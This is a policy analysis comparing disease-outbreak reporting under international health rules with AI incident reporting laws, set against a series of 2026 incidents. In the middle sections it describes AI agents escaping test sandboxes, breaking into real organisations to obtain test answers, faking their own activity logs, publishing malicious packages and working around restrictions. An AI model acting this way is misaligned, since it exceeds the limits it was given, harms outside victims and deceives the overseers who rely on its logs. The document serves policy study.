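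Past outbreaks give these officials good reason to worry. SARS began in southern China on 16 November 2002. The health ministry in Beijing reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to WHO 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected international travellers. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* puts the toll at more than 8,000 infections in 29 countries and $30 billion to $100 billion in costs to the world economy. The delay broke no rule then in force, but it did not protect China once the virus had spread. At the height of the outbreak, 110 countries restricted travel to or from China. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites an estimate that Chinese hotels lost 80% of their guests.

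In April 2009 Mexico promptly reported a new strain of influenza, as the revised regulations ask, and WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April. Twenty countries then banned Mexican pork, according to Bates and colleagues, although people were catching the virus from each other, not from meat. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified and announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days other governments imposed travel bans on all of southern Africa. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* concludes that when openness leads to such harm, hiding the severity of an outbreak is "an economically rational response".

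These cases are not isolated. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice in both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration of an emergency can itself set off such barriers. This helps explain the most common worry in the 2019 survey, since a focal point cannot know, on the day of the report, whether the event will stay between officials or become a declared emergency.

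### The incentive as an inequality

Economists have turned this dilemma into a formal model. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, treat it as a game in which a government holds private and imperfect evidence of an outbreak, and its trading partners draw conclusions from what it discloses. A much simpler version captures the main point. A government that cares only about its own costs will report if

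*C* − *H* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the restrictions that follow a report, *H* is the value of the help that the report brings, *p* is the chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway, and *L* is the loss if it does, including a larger epidemic and the blame for hiding it.

In a hypothetical outbreak, reporting would cost the country $100 million in lost trade and tourism and bring medical help worth $20 million, a net cost of $80 million. If the government says nothing, there is a 75% chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and a 25% chance that it spreads, at a cost of $240 million. The expected cost of saying nothing is 25% of $240 million, or $60 million. The government keeps quiet because that is $20 million less than the cost of reporting.

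Now suppose that other countries would lose $2 billion if the outbreak spread, and that a prompt report would have prevented the spread. Silence then costs them $500 million on average, but the government doesn't count this loss when deciding whether to report. Broberg calls this a cost–benefit asymmetry, because the reporting state pays for surveillance and containment and loses trade, while nearly everyone else benefits.

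The decision changes if any of the four quantities moves far enough:

- If the report brought help worth $50 million, its net cost would fall to $50 million and reporting would be cheaper.
- If a free press raised the chance of exposure from 25% to 40%, silence would cost $96 million on average and the government would report.
- If trading partners already suspected an outbreak and imposed restrictions costing $30 million on the silent country, silence would cost $90 million. This is why Malani and Laxminarayan find that some sanctions encourage disclosure.
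- If better tests made a report more convincing, and partners reacted with restrictions costing $120 million, the gap would widen. Better detection may therefore fail to produce more reports.

The same arithmetic explains why governments report late. Suppose that each week the outbreak has a 15% chance of dying out and a 5% chance of becoming public, which over time gives the same 25% risk of exposure. If the government waits a week and then reports, its expected cost is 5% of $240 million plus 80% of $80 million, or $76 million, compared with $80 million for reporting today. The calculation is the same the following week, so a government that intends to report can keep putting it off.

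Real governments don't calculate this neatly, but they do respond when they have more to gain or lose by reporting. Laxminarayan and colleagues studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at about $55 a dose, and its officials concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. Countries therefore had more to lose by reporting cases. In 1996, after a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa, WHO helped to set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show enough cases, which gave them something to gain by reporting.

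Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year while only the Saudi rule applied. It rose by about 6 points a year once vaccine was on offer. Measles reports from the same countries showed neither change. With measles as a comparison, the fall shrank to 3.4 points and the evidence for it weakened, but the rise remained.

Reporting fell most steeply outside the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long record of epidemics. A report of no cases from a country inside the belt would not have been credible. Countries with few past cases could stop reporting without arousing suspicion, and many did. The researchers caution that such data cannot prove cause. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, which accounts for some of the improvement. But that method should have helped the belt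 most, and reporting rose more outside it.

### Rules that leave room for doubt

Uncertainty over how to report an event tied for first among the factors that focal points named in 2019. Yet 96% of them said they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with WHO, and only 4% did not know how to reach their regional WHO contact. Their uncertainty is probably more about judging whether an event is notifiable than about the paperwork, which fits the disagreements that Haustein and colleagues found.

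The drafters deliberately kept the wording of Annex 2 broad, expecting that this would bring in more reports. Anema and colleagues suspect that it brought in fewer. A vague test gives officials discretion, and those under pressure from other ministries can use it to avoid reporting. Half of the focal points in their survey wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and 68% wanted more worked examples for training. A published example that closely matches the event at hand would help a focal point argue with a reluctant ministry, because the ministry would have to explain why this case is different.

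A recent death in Siberia shows how a gap in the rules can help a government that would rather say little. On 2 October 2026 WHO learned from press reports that a 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk had died after severe pneumonia. It wrote to the Russian authorities the next day, but their reply of 6 October did not identify the cause. WHO still had no confirmed diagnosis when it published a formal notice on 10 October. In Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting*, Judy Twigg points out that no international instrument requires states to report laboratory-acquired infections. The four questions of Annex 2 might still have required a notification, but Russian officials had to answer them. Twigg adds that Russia had a strong motive for silence because it had spent four years accusing Ukraine of running biological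 weapons laboratories.

### How far to believe officials about themselves

Only 5% of focal points in the 2019 survey said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Most of the reasons they gave were innocent, such as that the outbreak was local or the patients had already gone home, though one wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Wilson and colleagues likewise found no evidence of intentional non-compliance. The survey answers, taken at face value, would mean that governments almost never conceal outbreaks.

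There are several reasons to discount these survey replies. WHO commissioned the research, commented on the questionnaire and employed one of the researchers. Replies were anonymous, but the researchers warn that respondents may have given the answers they thought they should give. Seventy-five states did not reply, and a government with something to hide had little reason to. More important, focal points are responsible for complying. If a trade ministry delays a notification for a week, the focal point can truthfully say that nobody in the office decided against sending it. The same is true if a ministry never finishes its assessment, because it then makes no decision at all.

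Evidence that does not depend on officials' own accounts suggests more reluctance to report. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop analysed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that unwillingness, as well as inability, caused delay. A second study, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?*, compared the dates of official WHO reports with those on ProMED-mail, an email service on which health professionals share news of outbreaks. The gap between the two varied with a country's civil liberties and level of human development.

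Countries with a free press also tend to have more laboratories and better telephones, and these correlational studies cannot fully separate the effects. The meningitis data are less open to this objection, because nothing suggests that laboratories across much of Africa got worse in 1988 and recovered in 1996. The field epidemiologists also spoke more freely than the focal points, and 39% of them rated pressure not to report as having a high impact. But they were volunteers who answered in English, out of perhaps several thousand who could have taken part. On balance, outright concealment by a focal point seems rare, but delay by other officials who fear the consequences seems common, and surveys of focal points are a poor way to detect it.

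### What companies do under comparable duties

An AI rule would rely on companies for its first report, and companies have a long record under other reporting rules. Drug safety offers the most data. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported to the authorities with an estimate of the total. The median study found that 94% had gone unreported. Most of the missing reports should have come from doctors and hospitals, often under voluntary schemes, and a busy doctor may not connect a patient's symptoms with a drug.

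Manufacturers do much better once they have the information. American law gives them 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014. About 10% arrived late, and reports involving a patient's death were more likely to be late. A fixed deadline therefore seems to work most of the time when a company knows it has received a complaint, but less well when a patient has died. The data include only reports that companies eventually sent, so they don't show how many were never sent.

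Computer break-ins resemble AI incidents more closely, because outsiders often cannot see them. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% when a withheld one came to light. If the two groups of attacks had been equally serious, disclosure would have led to a smaller expected loss whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about one in five. However, the researchers conclude that managers tend to hold back the worse attacks, so the two groups probably were not equally serious. They also conclude that managers disclose when investors already put the likelihood of an attack at about 40%.

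Both studies find that candour declines as the news gets worse. This is a problem for a notification rule, because companies have the most reason to hide the events that matter most to other countries.

Companies also have little reason to warn each other. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models this as a prisoner's dilemma among many firms. Suppose each of six firms gains 1 from every other firm that discloses its security failures and loses 3 by disclosing its own. If all six disclose, each ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. But whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 3 if it stays silent, so none discloses and each gets 0. This result holds if the firms face the choice only once. Firms that deal with each other for years can retaliate against a silent partner, which may be why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum share some information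 without being legally required to.

### Which causes would weigh more for AI

Poverty would explain far fewer detection failures in AI than in health, because a frontier developer has a security team, keeps logs, and doesn't have to deliver paper forms by hand. A skilled thief could still go undetected, because a careful theft may show up only in the developer's own records, and not even there if the developer was logging the wrong things.

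Lack of authority would probably be a greater obstacle. The engineer who finds the theft has to persuade a manager, then lawyers and executives, before the company tells its government. The report then goes through a second chain of approvals, in which intelligence services and trade officials are likely to have a say. National health services often have two similar chains, from province to capital and from capital to WHO, and the interviews show that reports stop at both. Most countries also have no agency that is as obvious a recipient for AI incident reports as the health ministry is for disease reports.

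Fear is likely to be the strongest reason that thefts of model weights are reported late or not at all. Both sides of the inequality discourage reporting. A country that reports meningitis may receive vaccine, but nobody can offer a developer much help in recovering a copied file, so *H* is close to zero. The chance of exposure is also low. If it were 5% instead of 25%, with the same $80 million net cost of reporting, the loss from being found out would have to exceed $1.6 billion for reporting to be the less expensive choice.

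A company has more reason to report when its AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim may notice and trace the intrusion. With the original $240 million at stake and a 50% chance of exposure, silence would have an expected cost of $120 million, and the company would do better to report. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 fit this pattern because they concerned agents and not thefts, though the companies may have had no thefts to disclose. A sudden jump in a model's capability is the least likely to be exposed, since nobody outside the company can observe it before release. Developers like to advertise what their models can do, but they have less reason to advertise a dangerous skill that might lead a government to delay the product.

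Unclear wording would at first do more damage in AI than in health, because AI has no case definitions or past decisions to copy. But it should be easier to fix. WHO has to make its rule understood in clinics, farms and town halls across 196 countries. The first reports of AI incidents would come largely from a small number of frontier developers, and a regulator could work through practice cases with the staff of each one.

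## What AI companies must report now, and what happened in 2026

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In December 2026, only the EU and California requirements applied to frontier developers, because the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The two laws in force faced their first real test in the summer of 2026, when several leading companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests.

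### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the Act does not require reports of ordinary "incidents". Near misses and other hazards therefore fall outside the definition.

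The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or in hiring. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The article therefore probably doesn't apply to any systems yet.

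Frontier developers instead fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees such models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission (2025) has published a Code of Practice that gives signatories a fixed number of days to report each kind of incident.

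California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both use the term "critical safety incident". Their reporting sections, reproduced by CounselStack and the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), follow the same template but set different deadlines.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report go to another country? |
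|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | Authority of the member state where it happened | That authority must tell the Commission at once; no duty to tell states outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Act permits sharing with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement, but does not require it |
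| California, SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The state may pass it to the federal government; the law does not mention foreign governments |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office may pass it to "other governmental entities"; no duty |

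Illinois adopted a similar law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. Companies must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Law firms disagree about when the reporting duty starts. Wilson Sonsini says most of the law's provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the core duties, including incident reporting, start a year later.

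No rule in the table requires the authority that receives a report to pass it to another country's government. The European duty comes closest to international notification, because under it American developers report to the AI Office, a foreign authority that acts for 27 countries. American officials have no right to learn what the AI Office receives.

New York's 72-hour deadline equals the combined limit under the health rules, and California's 15 days is five times as long. The deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, a reasonable belief will be enough to start it, and under the Code of Practice, a reasonable suspicion that the company's model was involved is enough. All these deadlines start only after someone has noticed something, and none of the rules limits how long that may take.

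California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports through the state's online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Code requires a more detailed initial report, which must describe the chain of events, the harm and the people affected, the model's role, and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. The company may leave gaps if it states what it does not yet know. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

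### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
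- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

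Deception by a model is the only kind of event that triggers a report before anyone has been harmed, and it does so only when several conditions all hold.

If a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model, Californian law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, which the developer is badly placed to find out. If the developer has signed the European Code, it must report the theft within five days, the Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". This phrase covers both a thief copying the weights and a model copying itself.

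Even the Code leaves some room for argument. Its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act requires one of the four harms for an incident to count as serious. A company could argue that a theft with no known consequences is not yet a serious incident and that the five days have not begun. The better reading is that theft alone is enough, since the Code would otherwise have little reason to give it its own deadline. A lawyer could also describe the stolen weights as serious harm to property. But a company could still use the Act's definition to justify staying silent, much as officials under pressure can use the broad wording of Annex 2.

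The Code asks companies to include data on near misses only when these seem connected to a serious incident the companies are already reporting.

### The incidents, in the order they became public

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. No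 human appears to have instructed them to do so.

In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had cooperated through message boards without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026). Late that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a review they had carried out with OpenAI's permission. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, described the findings. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

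Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three took place during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because the test environment was set up incorrectly.

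In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database of customer or business records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used what it collected to get into a security company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

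The next disclosure came on 4 August from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government. It reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta also confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

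In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had taken over a German website. The same month, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January during an exercise that it had tried and failed to abandon. Also in September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

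On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

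| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Victims learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | June–July | Irregular activity seen in May | Hugging Face detected it | 16 July (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agents, German website | May | – | – | Early September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation later | 30 July |
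| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September | September |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | July | – | About two months later | October |

### How the laws applied

On 10 August a California legislative committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion in July. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either.

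Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report of the breach, though they do not regard the question as settled. The breach injured nobody, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. On their reading, the agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means they could find. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for tests designed to bring out the behaviour probably does not apply. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack that caused little financial loss and no injury falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, even if it shows what such agents could do.

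In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR review later found the faked logs, which make deception much more plausible. But the review came out weeks after the hearing, and OpenAI had let the reviewers in voluntarily. A developer that follows the Californian law literally must settle such questions before it knows whether it has to report, although the report is supposed to start the inquiry. The form makes this harder, because the company must explain why it thinks the event qualifies. California has no equivalent of a focal point telling WHO about a pneumonia whose cause is still unknown.

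The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because companies often suffer minor intrusions and reports of them could overwhelm a state office. The governor's office added that SB 53 allows for updates as threats evolve.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support the law's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state checks their claims. The aim is to give legislators more evidence, so that they don't have to choose between regulating too early and too late. The incident rule hardly seems to serve this aim if the most informative events of the year fell below its threshold. Ziosi and colleagues write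 that California still has to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

Others think the state could have had a better law. In 2024 the governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He was interpreting his own bill during an election campaign, and nobody can test his claim. OpenAI's leaders opposed the 2024 bill, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

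Europe's rule worked better. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The breach fits the Code's five-day category, which names cyberattacks. OpenAI's home state did not require it to tell anyone about the attack, which its agents had carried out. Arnold and Llerena had pointed out in July that the AI Office would soon hold information useful to public safety in the United States, and that the US government would need a confidentiality agreement with the EU to see it.

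One notification is weak evidence that the European rule works, because OpenAI had strong reason to report an event that was already in the news or about to be. A breach that nobody else had noticed would be a better test. In its July account, Anthropic says it told the company that ran the tests, the three organisations affected and the operators of the software site, but it does not mention any government. Under the Code, five days from 24 July would have ended on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published the account. Anthropic may have told the AI Office separately.

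GovAI makes a broader criticism. Several jurisdictions already had reporting duties in the summer of 2026, yet the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, the companies themselves, the victims and government testers. Kara takes this as a sign of important gaps in the rules, and four of the brief's recommendations concern what companies have to report or keep:

- They should have to report near misses.
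- The rules should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Every break-in listed above that has a published cause happened in a test, before or apart from any sale to customers.
- Investigators need better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it, but the public had to wait five days to learn whose it was.
- The law should specify which data developers must preserve. Anthropic found its January case in August only because it still had the records, and a company that deleted its logs after three months would have found nothing.

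The brief also recommends independent investigations and some legal protection for companies that report early, but these concern what happens after a report, not whether one is due. GovAI's criticism of the regimes seems right on near misses and testing, but it is less clear that the absence of official reports proves a gap in every case. California's law keeps reports confidential, and the state will not publish its first annual summary until 2027, so the public might not know if a company had submitted a report. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

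### Late detection and late disclosure

These cases, which critics and journalists often describe as slow reporting, involve both the time a company takes to discover an event and the time it then takes to tell someone. Deadlines in current law limit only the delay after discovery.

Anthropic's first three cases show how much this matters. The earliest dates from April, so Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover it. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and identified the incidents the next day. It contacted the victims three days after discovery, on Monday 27 July, and published on 30 July, six days after discovery. New York's 72-hour deadline, the strictest of the general deadlines, would have ended on that Monday. The January case went undiscovered for at least six months.

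Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, knew that the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, and that its monitoring had missed tests run by outside firms in particular. It had relied on the environment's set-up as a single layer of defence.

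The search found all three incidents within about a day, in records Anthropic had held since the spring. Unlike a health ministry that lacks the laboratory to identify a virus, Anthropic had everything it needed to find the incidents, but it had no reason to check until OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic has since encouraged other developers to run similar reviews.

Even a determined search can miss cases. The July review used AI agents to pick out the relevant records, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If a rule had required developers to certify that they knew of no incidents, Anthropic could have signed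 in good faith on 30 July and been wrong.

OpenAI's delay is harder to classify. The company has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before its disclosure. It disclosed late if its staff understood in May that agents were acting outside their limits, but it detected the problem late if they misread what they saw. The METR review cannot settle this because OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question. OpenAI did not respond to the site's request for comment. The same question applies even more strongly to the German website case, which the public learned of from Reuters about four months after it happened.

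The Philadelphia case involved both delays. The police complained that the false tip took too long to detect and to report, and a resident who heard of it only in October could not tell which had taken longer. The tip did no known damage, but officers might have wasted time on it, and no law in the table would have required Anthropic to tell the police about it.

These cases also complicate the argument that companies will report break-ins because victims may notice them. Hugging Face did notice, and published its statement five days before OpenAI's. But the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so Anthropic disclosed three incidents that might never have come to light. OpenAI had just shown that a company could survive such an admission. Anthropic might have disclosed the incidents anyway, but OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier, since the second company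 to admit a failure attracts less attention than the first. Regulators cannot count on the goodwill that a few companies showed in one summer, particularly for events that would embarrass companies more.

Anthropic's explanation of its models' behaviour changed between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had mostly acted on a false belief that everything they met was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that this was too generous, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the target was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should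 not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

Some of the facts changed too. The July account of the Opus 4.7 incident mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, and the September account added that the model had deleted records. The victims still needed the July account, because it let them start repairing their systems. If Anthropic had waited until it could explain the cause, they would have learned of the incident about six weeks later.

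## Stolen or leaked model weights

Gomez and colleagues would put an AI event on the always-notify list before any harm has occurred only if it meets three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. Theft of model weights clearly meets the conditions on time and visibility, but whether it meets the condition on harm depends on the model.

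### The three conditions applied to weights

There is little time to act because weights are a file that can be copied quickly. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief can copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If the developer caps the traffic leaving its data centre at ten megabits per second, copying takes about nine days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression makes such theft easier. If the thief first shrinks the file to a tenth of its size, the nine days become 22 hours. Officials abroad also have little time, because seizing a server does not contain the leak once the thief has made a second copy.

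Nobody can recall a stolen or leaked copy of a model's weights. When a customer misuses a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can close the account or shut the model down, but it can do neither when the model runs on a thief's computers. Gomez and colleagues assess whether people can undo an incident in four steps. They consider whether someone can stop the process, whether the responsible party can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover. If control is gone for good, they treat everything after that step as fully irreversible. A stolen model fails at the control step as soon as there is a copy that nobody can find. An ordinary breach assessment would miss this because it looks at whether a company can restore its own systems, and the developer still has its weights.

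The likelihood of severe harm is much harder to establish. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, since even a state such as Russia lacks the computing hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. That leaves private uses such as research, spying and attacks, only some of which would endanger other countries. No publicly known theft of weights has led to mass casualties, and Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, none of which was a theft of weights. If "likely" means more likely than not, the theft of even a dangerous model probably would not meet the condition.

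A weaker reading is easier to defend. Gomez and colleagues borrow an argument from the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value in itself when a decision has uncertain effects and may cause irreversible damage. Suppose a stolen model has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, and a prompt notice would prevent one such disaster in ten. The notice is then worth $10 million on average, far more than the cost of the time officials spend handling it. The argument works only for a model that can do something very dangerous, so the theft of one that can do little more than draft advertisements can be left to the local police.

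The visibility condition is met because the developer sees only the theft and later victims see only an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face involved no stolen weights, but it left the victim with a similar problem. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported, but it needed OpenAI to confirm this. OpenAI could check records of what its agents had done, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen has no records of what the copy does.

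### What an injury requirement does to the timing

The injury requirement in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) can delay a report of stolen weights by months. Suppose a thief copies a model on 1 March and the developer discovers the theft the next day. On 1 May a criminal group uses the copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. Investigators trace the attack to the stolen model on 1 September. The developer then has 15 days to report, so its report is due on 16 September, 198 days after it discovered the theft. The law's 24-hour rule for emergencies would not make the report due sooner, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If discovering the theft had started a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on 5 March.

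Adding property damage to the definition would not help much, because someone would still have to connect the damage to the theft. The law's section on employees who report dangers uses this wider definition, which Gomez and colleagues quote. It also covers theft that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property".

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to a workable rule. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says it required developers to report "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and named the compromise or release of weights as a possible source of that harm. A developer could have reported the theft on 5 March under that wording. The governor negotiated amendments with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the final law uses California's definition.

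### Three leaks on record

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. Within about a week an anonymous user posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but other copies kept circulating.

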